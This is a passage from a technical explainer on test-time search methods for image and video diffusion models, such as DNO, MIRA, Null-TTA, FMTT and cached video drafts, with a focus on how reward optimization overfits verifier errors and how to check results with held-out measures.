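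Backpropagation takes less compute when the generator needs only one step. *ReNO* (2024) optimizes the noise of such generators for a weighted sum of several rewards, with a penalty on the noise and a cap on the size of each gradient.

### Why the noise stops looking like noise

Gaussian noise with 16,384 numbers almost always has a length close to √16,384 = 128. All-zero noise has the highest probability density, but a random draw practically never comes near it. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion all-zero noise, the image showed nothing recognizable. They also tried drawing a quarter of the numbers at random and filling the rest with copies of them. This noise has about the right length, but the image was still poor, so rescaling noise to its normal length is not enough to keep it typical.

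Gradient search can raise the score a lot while barely changing the noise. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 16,384 numbers in the noise, with weights of equal size, half positive and half negative. In a random draw, most contributions cancel, and best-of-64 finds a score about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Moving every number by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.1 × √16,384 = 12.8 standard deviations, while changing the length of the noise by about half a percent.

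Real scores are not simple sums, but they also respond to many small changes at once. *Spectral Evolution Search* argues that reward models are oversensitive to fine-grained features, so the fastest way to raise the score is often to change texture instead of content. When DNO optimized PickScore for 30 steps, unnatural patterns built up in the textured parts of the picture. Harsh contrast and oversaturated colours are also common. Best-of-N can select an oversaturated image if the model happens to generate one, but it can't combine thousands of tiny changes that all raise the verifier's score.

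The same concern arises in training. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that methods with direct access to reward gradients are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning, which uses only the scores.

Tang and colleagues give a simple example with the prompt "black duck" and average pixel brightness as the reward. After about 20 gradient steps the duck looked blue, and after 50 it was white. They call this out-of-distribution reward hacking because the model would not ordinarily make such an image for the prompt. They attribute it to the noise becoming very unlike Gaussian noise, since a network trained on Gaussian noise can make large errors on such input.

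### Testing whether the noise looks Gaussian

DNO's remedy is a penalty based on a statistical test. The test cuts the noise into m pieces of k numbers each, usually with k = 2, and calculates two quantities:

- M₁ is the length of the average piece, which should be close to 0.
- M₂ is the distance between the pieces' covariance matrix and the identity matrix. It should also be close to 0, because the numbers should have variance 1 and no correlation.

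Two standard inequalities then limit how likely Gaussian noise is to have values this large:

p₁ = min(1, 2 · exp(−m · M₁² / 2k))

p₂ = min(1, 2 · exp(−m · max(√(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m), 0)² / 2))

Both formulas in the paper have "max" where the outer "min" should be. This must be a mistake, because with "max" neither value could fall below 1. For ordinary noise, both values are usually at or near 1. If the search raises all 16,384 numbers by 0.05, M₁ becomes about 0.07 and p₁ falls to about 0.00007.

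Gaussian noise remains Gaussian when its numbers change places, so the test repeats the calculation on 100 random shuffles. The smallest result, P(z), indicates how typical the noise is. For the search itself, Tang and colleagues use an average over shuffles, which is smoother, and maximize

r(G(z)) + γ · average over shuffles of (log p₁ + log p₂).

The penalty is zero while the noise passes the test, and it grows as the noise becomes less typical. The coefficient γ was 1 for brightness and 0.1 for the scores trained on human ratings.

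This penalty can miss two kinds of unusual noise. Because it averages over random shuffles, it depends on which numbers the noise contains but not on where they are. Sorting the numbers from smallest at the top of the image to largest at the bottom would leave the penalty unchanged, although no random draw looks like that. The earlier example with 12.8 standard deviations would also usually pass. Half of its numbers go up and half go down, so their average stays near 0 and their variance rises only from 1 to 1.01.

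Later methods address the first gap by constraining the noise's spatial patterns. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) adds a penalty based on the power spectrum, which measures how much of the noise lies in broad versus fine patterns. Sorted noise would be penalized because most of it forms one broad pattern. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, instead reshape each gradient to have the statistics of white Gaussian noise. On FLUX, this reached an aesthetic score comparable to that of the best penalty-based method in 30% of the time. Neither method can rule out a change that looks like random noise but happens to exploit the verifier's errors.

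### Results with and without the penalty

Tang and colleagues chose rewards that conflicted with the prompt, optimizing brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones. On average over 1,000 seeds, the reward rose somewhat more slowly with the penalty, but the images matched their prompts better throughout, according to CLIPScore and a vision-language model. In examples with nearly equal brightness, the rabbit stayed black with the penalty but lost its colour without it. With the penalty, the search could still brighten the picture by changing the background.

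The penalty helped less with the LAION aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore, which partly reward normal-looking pictures. When the aesthetic score was the target, HPSv2 and PickScore fell during the search without the penalty but not with it, while the aesthetic score rose about equally fast either way. This is evidence that the penalty helps, but both held-out scores are built on CLIP, like the aesthetic score, and the study did not ask people to compare the images.

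### MIRA's case against constraining the noise

In October 2025, Zhai and colleagues argued that the constraint should apply to the image instead, because two similar noises can lead to very different images. Their proof uses a toy process in which each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds fresh noise with variance σ². After many steps, the KL divergence between the results of two starting values z₁ and z₂ is approximately

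(θ² − 1) / (2σ²) · (z₁ − z₂)².

With σ = 1 and starting values 0.1 apart, this is 0.015 nats if θ is 2 and 2.0 nats if θ is 20. Since θ can be any size, no single limit on the noise works for every generator.

The argument is weaker against DNO than it looks. For any one generator, θ is fixed, so a small enough change in the noise limits the change in the output. DNO's penalty also allows any noise that looks Gaussian, however far it is from the starting noise, on the assumption that such noise gives an ordinary image. The gaps in DNO's test for Gaussian noise are a more direct reason to doubt it.

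Zhai and colleagues' method, MIRA, tries to minimize

−reward + β · KL(images from z ‖ images from the original noise z₀).

Nobody can calculate this divergence for a real generator, so they replace it in three stages. First, they use the divergence between whole denoising paths, which is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images. Each step of a path is Gaussian, so this becomes a sum of squared distances. They then rewrite these distances using the network's score, which here means the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The resulting algorithm is short:

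1. Generate an image from z₀ and calculate S₀, the sum over all steps of σ_t² · ‖score‖², where σ_t² is the noise variance at that step.
2. Generate an image from the current noise z and calculate S in the same way.
3. Calculate the loss, −reward + β · (S₀ − S).
4. Change z by gradient descent to lower the loss, and return to step 2. MIRA does this 50 times.

S₀ is the same in every round, so it does not affect the gradient. The published algorithm therefore maximizes reward + β · S, and the original image affects only the starting point. The score is essentially the predicted noise, rescaled and negated, so this term discourages paths on which the network predicts unusually little noise. That may well prevent blank or flat pictures, but it does not limit how much the new image can differ from the original.

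### How MIRA compares with DNO

Zhai and colleagues tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 45 animal prompts, using DNO with its noise penalty. GPT-4o judged whether each image was better than one made without search. These are the results with the aesthetic score as the target.

| Search | Minutes per image | Aesthetic (target) | CLIPScore | Preferred to no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
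| None | 0.04 | 5.37 | – | – |
| Best-of-50 | 1.64 | 6.11 | 24.07 | 56% |
| DNO | 5 | 9.04 | 22.96 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 25.96 | 60% |

DNO gained by far the most on the target score, but its images matched their prompts worst. For the prompt "generate an image of a fly", it produced a high-scoring picture without a fly. MIRA's images matched their prompts best, but it gained less than half as much on the target score as best-of-50 and took three times as long. With 45 prompts, the margin of error on the last column is about 14 percentage points, so the difference there between MIRA and best-of-50 could be due to chance.

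Zhai and colleagues also measured drift, or how far the images move from the model's usual ones. By MIRA's own penalty, DNO's drift grew with every round while MIRA's stayed near zero, which is expected because only MIRA optimizes that quantity. CMMD, a separate measure, is better evidence. The CMMD between the optimized images and 900 ordinary ones was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA, where lower means closer. But unoptimized images also have low drift, and MIRA's images scored only slightly higher than those.

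GPT-4o preferred MIRA to DNO in 80% of comparisons on the aesthetic task, 78% when the target was brightness and 64% when it was darkness. Its instructions were to avoid vibrant colours, extreme sharpening and oversaturated pictures, which are typical faults of DNO's images. This probably favoured MIRA, but it can't explain the whole result, because people without such instructions preferred MIRA about as often on the aesthetic task.

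The advantage was smaller on newer generators. With HPSv2 as the target, people preferred MIRA to DNO 55.75% of the time on SDXL, and to ReNO 63.35% of the time on the one-step SDXL-Turbo. These tests used 50 prompts, so the SDXL result may be due to chance.

When the methods ran for equal time with aesthetics as the target, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's outputs to those of best-of-50 in only 53% of comparisons and to those of DAS in 38%. MIRA did much better when the target was brightness or darkness, winning at least 78% of comparisons against each. Its main strength seems to be limiting over-optimization when the reward conflicts with the prompt. When the reward is reasonable, best-of-N or DAS does about as well or better.

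### Changing the text embedding instead

Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, leave the noise alone and optimize part of the text input. Many generators run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty text, and exaggerate the difference:

prediction = prediction(empty) + s · (prediction(prompt) − prediction(empty)).

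The guidance scale s is usually well above 1. Null-TTA changes the embedding of the empty text so that the preview scores higher. The argument for this is that embeddings represent meaning, so changing them changes what the picture shows, whereas changing the noise can add meaningless pixel patterns.

At each denoising step, Null-TTA maximizes the preview's reward minus two penalties, one for changing the network's prediction for the current noisy image and one for moving the embedding away from its original value. The first penalty compares the original and changed predictions on the same noisy image, so unlike MIRA's, it directly limits how much each step can change. After each optimization, the method draws three possible continuations and keeps the one with the best preview.

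The results with PickScore as the target support the argument:

| Search | PickScore (target) | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.23 | 0.34 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 0.290 | 5.08 | 0.40 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.289 | 5.38 | 0.87 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.294 | 5.43 | 0.95 |

Null-TTA had the highest target score and the highest score on all three held-out measures. DNO raised the target score more than DAS did, but it barely improved ImageReward and lowered the aesthetic score. In a blind test, sixteen people ranked images from the three methods and put Null-TTA first 42% of the time, DNO 31% and DAS 27%. The test did not include images made without search, so it does not show how much any of the methods improved on the original model.

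A reward unrelated to quality gives a different result. When the target was a small JPEG file, every held-out score fell below its value without search:

| Search | File size (target) | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 kB | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.24 | 0.34 |
| DNO | 30.1 kB | 0.190 | 0.236 | 3.99 | −1.54 |
| Null-TTA | 33.7 kB | 0.204 | 0.253 | 4.65 | −0.89 |

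Null-TTA achieved 93% of DNO's reduction in file size with 66% of DNO's loss in ImageReward. Searching the embedding therefore did less damage, but it did not prevent reward hacking. Making a picture plain and empty is a meaningful change that reduces file size, so a search restricted to meaningful changes can still find it.

The embedding space also does not seem to prevent hacking by itself, because the results depend on the penalties. When Kim, Gouk and Hospedales optimized HPSv2 and cut the penalty on moving the embedding to a fifth of its strength, ImageReward fell from 0.74 to 0.30, below the original model's 0.33, and HPSv2 did not improve.

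One reason may be that most points in this space don't correspond to any text. The embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, more than the starting noise, and the search can change them freely. The method also reduces its penalties as denoising proceeds, and in the published schedule they are zero for the last 13 of 100 steps, when the method optimizes hardest. The layout is settled by then but fine texture is not, so a verifier's oversensitivity to texture could do the most harm in these steps.

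### Better forecasts with flow maps

Null-TTA and DAS take their gradients from previews. Early in sampling, a preview is a blurry average, and using the gradient to raise its score may not improve the finished picture. Sabour and colleagues replace the preview with a forecast from a flow map, a network trained to jump from a noisy image directly to the image the ODE sampler would reach. They trained one from FLUX.1-dev in about four hours on eight GPUs.

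Their method, Flow Map Trajectory Tilting (FMTT), adds one term to each step of an SDE sampler:

extra movement = ε · t · gradient of r(forecast) · step length

Here ε sets the amount of randomness and t rises from 0 to 1, so the reward has more influence as denoising continues. For images, the method also advances several candidates together and keeps those whose forecasts score highest.

A two-dimensional test shows the effect of poor forecasts. The model produced points on a ring, and the reward favoured a zigzag pattern within it. Because the researchers knew the correct reward-tilted distribution, they could measure how far each sampler's output was from it.

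| Sampler steps | Forecast | Average reward | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Preview | 0.917 | 3.973 |
| 50 | Flow map | 0.621 | 0.043 |
| 500 | Preview | 0.976 | 3.717 |
| 500 | Flow map | 0.971 | 0.031 |

With previews, the points collapsed into a few small clumps that scored very well but missed most of the target. At 500 steps, the average rewards were almost the same, so one could not detect the failure from the reward alone. The reward defined the target correctly, so the forecast caused this over-optimization.

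The forecast also mattered on UniGenBench++, with Skywork-VL Reward as the target and a separate vision-language model as the grader:

| Search | NFE | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256, FLUX.1-dev | 11,520 | 73.8% |
| FMTT with previews | 11,520 | 72.9% |
| FMTT with a one-step flow map | 3,840 | 74.9% |
| FMTT with a two-step flow map | 6,720 | 75.6% |
| Best-of-256, FLUX.1-schnell | 1,024 | 77.4% |

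Gradients from previews did no better than best-of-N, while flow maps did slightly better with less computation. But best-of-N with the faster FLUX.1-schnell beat them all with the fewest network runs. Sabour and colleagues suggest that this generator produces less varied images, concentrated on high-quality ones.

On GenEval, the reward combined PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIPScore, but not the benchmark's own evaluator. FMTT scored 0.79, while best-of-N on the flow map itself scored 0.73 with less than a tenth of FMTT's NFE. ReNO scored only 0.71 with nearly as many NFE as FMTT.

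Gradients are most useful when the generator almost never makes what the user wants. Sabour and colleagues used them to generate a bicycle with square wheels and a coffee cup with its handle on the inside, while the base model drew ordinary bicycles and cups. A constraint that keeps every image close to the model's usual output would make such requests harder to satisfy.

The reward can be wrong even when the forecast of it is accurate. This method produced the clock with "4:45" written on its face, and the finished image scored highly, as forecast. A flow map gives a better gradient for the verifier's errors as well as for real quality, so the search can exploit both more efficiently.

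### What each constraint leaves open

| Method | What it constrains | What the search can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| DNO without a penalty | Nothing | Untypical noise and any error in the verifier |
| DNO with its penalty | The values in the noise | Spatial patterns, and small changes that line up with the verifier's errors |
| Spectral methods | The values and spatial patterns of the noise | Changes that look random but line up with the verifier's errors |
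| MIRA | The size of the network's score during denoising, as a stand-in for the image distribution | Images that keep this size normal but depart from the prompt |
| Null-TTA | The text embedding and the change in each prediction | Meaningful changes that the verifier overrates, and fine texture in the last steps |
| FMTT | The accuracy of the forecast | Any error in the verifier |

None of these constraints tests whether the verifier's scores are accurate. Even if they limited the noise or the image distribution perfectly, optimization could still produce an ordinary image that the verifier overrates, as can happen with best-of-N.

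*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) also moves the search into training. It trains a network to adjust the noise, using scores but no reward gradients. This avoids repeated scoring for each image, but if the network learns to exploit a verifier error, that error could affect every image it helps to make.

A user with a sound verifier and an ordinary prompt should try best-of-N first. If good candidates are too rare, gradient search may find one, but the user must choose when to stop. DNO and MIRA generate a complete image each round, so the user can choose the number of rounds the same way as N, by comparing held-out scores on trial prompts.

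## Searching for better videos

The same kinds of search work on video generators, but each candidate takes much longer to make. In *CachedSearch* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), Wan2.1-1.3B, a small open video model, took 68.3 seconds to make one 81-frame clip on an NVIDIA GH200 GPU. Best-of-64 would take 73 minutes with that model and about six hours with the larger Wan2.1-14B. Generating two clips at once did not help, because a single clip already kept the GPU fully busy.

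A video can also fail in more ways than an image. Things have to move as the prompt describes, keep their shape from frame to frame and behave in a physically plausible way. *Test-Time Scaling for Video Diffusion Models via Diagnosis-Guided Candidate Recycling* (2026) notes that video rewards are especially hard to build because video generation is open-ended and people judge it subjectively.

### What an average over frames misses

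The simplest video verifier scores a few frames with an image model and averages the results. Saini and colleagues used ImageReward on eight evenly spaced frames out of 81. The other 73 don't affect the average, and neither does the order of the eight, so reversing them would give the same score. If one frame scores higher than the rest, a clip frozen on that frame would score higher than the original.

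VBench, a widely used video benchmark, rates 16 qualities separately. Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used six of its measures as rewards in *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search*. The last column below follows from how each measure works.

| Measure | How it works | Score of a frozen clip |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Compares each frame's DINO features with those of the first and previous frames | Perfect |
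| Motion smoothness | Removes every second frame, reconstructs it from its neighbours and measures the error | Close to perfect |
| Aesthetic quality | Averages the LAION aesthetic score over frames | Same as the still image |
| Imaging quality | Rates blur, noise and overexposure in each frame | Same as the still image |
| Text-video consistency | Compares embeddings of the prompt and eight frames | Can be high if the prompt describes no action |
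| Dynamic degree | Adds up the optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves between frames | Lowest possible |

Only dynamic degree directly rewards movement, so a simple average of the six could favour a clip that is little more than a photograph.

Oshima and colleagues calculate dynamic degree as log(total flow)/16, to bring it into the same range as the other measures. This makes a loss of movement look small. With natural logarithms, a clip with half the movement scores only 0.043 lower, and one with 8% less movement scores 0.005 lower.

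### Does movement fall as other scores rise?

To compare the measures, Oshima and colleagues made 64 clips per prompt with Latte, a video generator with 1.1 billion parameters. Dynamic degree tended to correlate negatively with many of the other measures. When they chose the best of the 64 clips by subject consistency, motion smoothness or aesthetic quality alone, the results often lacked movement. Choosing by dynamic degree alone often gave clips that were inconsistent from frame to frame. They show example clips but don't count how often either problem occurred, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

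Even a weak correlation between score and movement can matter. If both are normally distributed, the highest-scoring clip's expected difference from average movement is the correlation multiplied by its expected lead over the average score, with both measured in standard deviations. With a correlation of −0.2, best-of-8 would lower movement by 0.28 standard deviations and best-of-64 by 0.47. If the standard deviation of movement between seeds is 30% of the average, the selected clips would move about 9% and 14% less than average.

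Oshima and colleagues dealt with the conflict by weighting the six measures. They tried every combination of the weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and kept the one whose weighted score correlated best with ratings from Gemini 1.5 or GPT-4o. They instructed these models to mark a clip down for too little movement in an action scene or too much in a still one. Dynamic degree got a large weight for prompts such as a cattle stampede and a small one for prompts such as a cat looking at the camera, so one set of weights is unlikely to suit every prompt.

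The weighted score also saves time. The search scores 1,600 partial clips per prompt, and scoring them all with a vision-language model would take nearly seven hours at 15 seconds per call. The weighted score needs only 64 calls per prompt to calibrate its weights and none during the search.

They then used VideoScore, a model trained on human ratings, as a held-out verifier. It rates five qualities from 1 to 4. The table shows the results on 30 everyday captions from the MSR-VTT dataset, with weights calibrated on three sets of prompts.

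| Weights from | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Dynamic degree | Match with prompt | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 2.32 | 2.01 | 2.91 | 2.67 | 2.07 |
| The same captions | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.88 | 2.74 | 2.28 |
| Medium-motion prompts | 2.49 | 2.26 | 2.89 | 2.73 | 2.31 |
| High-motion prompts | 2.36 | 2.03 | 2.90 | 2.68 | 2.10 |

Dynamic degree fell in every search, but by at most 0.03, while the other four scores rose. Temporal consistency rose by up to 0.26. The weights from high-motion prompts reduced dynamic degree the least but barely improved the other scores.

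The trade-off looks small with calibrated weights. But VideoScore's dynamic degree is a learned rating, not a measurement of movement, and Saini and colleagues' results show that it can rise when movement falls. Three human raters generally preferred the clips found by search to those generated without it, which is better evidence that the clips improved.

### Searching with cheap drafts

In July 2026, Saini and colleagues proposed generating each candidate with less computation by reusing earlier calculations, a technique called caching. After each run of the network, the program stores the difference between the network's output and its input. At later steps, it adds this difference to the new input instead of running the network. It keeps a running total of how much the input has changed, and runs the network again once the total passes a threshold, τ. The network always runs in the first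 five and last five of the 50 steps.

With τ = 0.10, the program skips about half the steps and makes a clip in 34.7 seconds. The search has three stages:

1. Make a cheap draft from each seed.
2. Score the drafts with ImageReward, averaged over eight frames.
3. Generate the best draft's seed again without skipping any steps.

The third stage works because the ODE sampler always makes the same full-quality clip from the same seed. These are the results on 50 prompts with eight seeds each:

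| Search | Seconds per prompt | Gain in ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 273 | 0.514 |
| Best-of-8 | 547 | 0.752 |
| Eight drafts, winner regenerated | 346 | 0.712 |

The drafts kept 95% of best-of-8's gain in 63% of the time. Other ways to make drafts with less compute did worse. When Saini and colleagues averaged the share of the gain kept on each prompt, caching kept 90% and drafts with 25 steps kept 73%. Drafts with about half as many pixels kept none, because the same seed produces a different video at a different resolution.

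The verifier that chose the clips also measured all these gains. To test whether the gains held under a different verifier, Saini and colleagues scored the clips for 467 prompts with VideoScore. Choosing the best of eight full-quality clips by ImageReward gave, on average, 21% of the VideoScore gain from choosing by VideoScore itself. Choosing by ImageReward raised the average VideoScore by only about 0.03 points.

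The two verifiers ranked the eight clips for each prompt quite differently, with a median correlation of 0.24. Some of the disagreement may be because VideoScore gave most clips for the same prompt nearly the same score. ImageReward's rankings of drafts and full clips had a median correlation of 0.905, so the choice of verifier affects which clip wins much more than the use of drafts does.

### Slower clips can score higher

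Skipping steps also reduced movement. Saini and colleagues compared the winning draft with the full version from the same seed, using 50 pairs at each threshold. A positive number in the last two columns means the draft scored higher.

| Threshold τ | Optical flow of draft | ImageReward difference | VideoScore difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | – | +0.008 | +0.036 |
| 0.10 | −3.1% | +0.037 | +0.058 |
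| 0.20 | −8.0% | +0.028 | +0.129 |

ImageReward scored the draft at least as high as the full version in about 60% of pairs. VideoScore, which scores 24 frames and is supposed to measure movement, also gave the drafts higher scores. At τ = 0.20, even its dynamic-degree rating was higher for the draft in 92% of pairs, although the drafts had 8% less optical flow.

Saini and colleagues suggest that slower scenes have less motion blur and fewer momentary deformations, so their individual frames look better. If so, a search with either verifier could favour seeds that produce slow clips.

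The evidence on ImageReward is weak. With 50 pairs, 60% is within the margin of error of an even split. The search also chose each draft for its high ImageReward score, so part of that score was probably luck that the full version did not share. Consistent with this, at τ = 0.10 the draft's advantage grew from 0.012 with two candidates to 0.037 with eight. The VideoScore result is stronger because the search did not use VideoScore to choose the drafts, and VideoScore favored them more as the threshold rose.

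These pairs show that neither score reliably penalizes a loss of movement. Skipping steps also reduces flicker slightly and changes fine detail, so VideoScore may have scored the drafts higher partly for those reasons. The pairs do not show that search reduces movement, because both clips in a pair come from the same seed and the difference in movement comes from the skipped steps. A test of search would compare the winner's movement with that of the other candidates.

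Regenerating the selected video without caching restores the movement that caching removed. It doesn't help when a verifier gives higher scores to seeds that produce slow clips even without caching.

### Scoring a video before it is finished

A search can also save time by dropping poor candidates early, if the verifier can judge their previews. *Verifier Matters* (Baraldi, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Latte and CogVideoX, another video generator. It measured the correlation between a verifier's scores for the preview and the finished clip.

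They tested three verifiers. VideoReward is a vision-language model trained on human preferences that adds up ratings for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. VisionReward combines answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. The third is a weighted combination of VBench measures like the one Oshima and colleagues used.

| Generator and verifier | 5% of steps | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
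|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latte, VideoReward | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Latte, VisionReward | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Latte, VBench measures | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| CogVideoX, VideoReward | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| CogVideoX, VisionReward | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| CogVideoX, VBench measures | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

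The first previews were almost useless, as they were for ImageReward on images. CogVideoX's previews became informative much sooner than Latte's, so when to start dropping candidates depends on the generator. A high correlation shows only that a verifier's preview scores predict its later scores, which could be true even of a verifier that gives higher scores to still clips.

Baraldi and colleagues then trained VideoReward to evaluate early previews. They made 1,000 pairs of clips, each pair from one prompt and two seeds. They used the original VideoReward to label the better finished clip in each pair, then trained the new version to predict that label from the previews. This needed no new human ratings.

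On 120 validation samples from Latte, the correlation rose from −0.12 to 0.46 at 5% of the steps and from 0.09 to 0.50 at 15%. At 30%, where the original already did fairly well, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. For CogVideoX it rose from 0.18 to 0.47 at 5%.

The trained verifier also helped beam search. The table gives VideoReward scores for Latte with 1,200 NFE per clip, or 50 NFE without search.

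| Prompts | No search | Best-of-N | Beam search, original verifier | Beam search, trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | −1.91 | −0.88 | 0.15 | 1.18 |
| Little motion | −2.20 | −0.09 | −0.14 | 0.45 |
| Medium motion | −1.82 | −0.85 | −0.34 | −0.09 |
| High motion | −2.68 | −1.33 | −1.21 | −0.90 |

Training the verifier raised the score by 1.03 on MSR-VTT (the paper's text gives 1.13) and by 0.25 to 0.59 on the other prompts. The smaller gains may be due to chance, because the scores probably vary at random by a few tenths of a point. A larger search would normally raise the target score, but the search with the trained verifier scored lower on MSR-VTT with 2,000 NFE (0.83) than with 1,200. With 2,000 NFE, the original verifier also did better on prompts with little motion (1.12 against 0.95).

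These scores also come from VideoReward, the model that steered the search and supplied the training labels. The experiment shows that better early evaluations help a search find clips that VideoReward scores higher, but it doesn't show that people would prefer those clips.

Dropping candidates too early can make a search worse than best-of-N. Baraldi and colleagues tested successive halving, which drops the lower-scoring half of the candidates at regular intervals. With Latte and the original verifier, it scored −1.54 on MSR-VTT at 1,200 NFE, well below best-of-N's −0.88. But with CogVideoX and the trained verifier, it scored 2.03 at 200 NFE, higher than best-of-N's 1.65.

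### Three video search methods

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Video-T1*, compared best-of-N with Tree-of-Frames, a search for generators that make a video frame by frame. Tree-of-Frames tries several continuations of each partial video and keeps the most promising, changing the judge's question as the video grows:

- For the first frame, the judge checks the objects, colours and positions in the prompt.
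- For the middle frames, it checks whether the action matches the prompt and whether the motion is continuous and plausible.
- At the end, it rates the whole video and its match with the prompt.

The judge also waits until a frame is clear enough to assess. Liu and colleagues report that benchmark results improved consistently with more candidates, and that the tree search gave high-quality results with much less computation than best-of-N. The last stage also reasonably aims to limit artifacts from excessive motion, but a judge that penalises motion too strictly will favour still clips.

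Oshima and colleagues' diffusion latent beam search works with generators that denoise all the frames together. It runs about six quick deterministic steps to the end and scores the result, rather than the usual one-step preview. With Wan2.1-1.3B and 81-frame clips, it reached a calibrated reward of 0.373 using 2,500 NFE, while best-of-256 reached 0.360 using 12,800. In a separate comparison across several generators, three people preferred its clips to those of best-of-64, even though it used fewer NFE.

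Oshima and colleagues also tried two image methods from earlier sections, FK steering and DAS, on video. FK steering did not beat best-of-N. DAS ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte GPU with Latte, because calculating reward gradients through a whole video takes far more memory than through one image. Their own search method used 38.9 gigabytes.

EvoSearch, the method in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (2025), avoids previews by scoring only finished clips. It starts with random noises, makes a clip from each and keeps a few of the best unchanged. To make each new candidate, it picks a small group of clips at random and mixes the noise of the best one with fresh noise, as zero-order search does. Later rounds change partly denoised clips instead, so they don't repeat the early denoising steps.

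When VideoReward was both the search target and the measure, EvoSearch scored 32.8% higher than best-of-N on Wan2.1-1.3B and 23.6% higher on the larger HunyuanVideo. As with ImageReward, the percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary.

### Checking a video search

A trial with 50 prompts and eight seeds each takes about 7.6 GPU-hours with Wan2.1-1.3B. The general procedure for held-out verifiers is the same as for images, but video needs four additional checks:

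1. **Measure optical flow.** Compare the winner's flow with the average of all the candidates for its prompt, which requires no extra clips. Report the percentage change, because a logarithmic score makes losses look small. Keep action prompts separate from still ones. Camera shake and flicker also raise flow, so a higher value isn't always better.
2. **Use a held-out verifier made for video.** If VideoReward steers the search, VideoScore can evaluate the result. Its dynamic-degree rating should not replace the flow measurement.
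3. **Report VBench dimensions separately.** Look for a fall in dynamic degree alongside rises in subject consistency and motion smoothness, which an average could hide. The EvoSearch study's evaluation also covers physics and human fidelity, which frame scores largely miss.
4. **Have people watch the clips play.** Run the same blind comparison as for images, with the clips playing at normal speed. Ask separately which clip looks better, which moves more naturally and which shows the action in the prompt. Still frames would hide the same faults from people that they hide from an image verifier.

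If clips show less movement on prompts that call for action, the user can give dynamic degree more weight, or discard the two candidates with the least flow and use the verifier to choose among the other six. The second option avoids rewarding movement without limit, which made clips inconsistent in the best-of-64 examples. None of these studies tested such a cut-off, so the user should compare results with and without it on new prompts.
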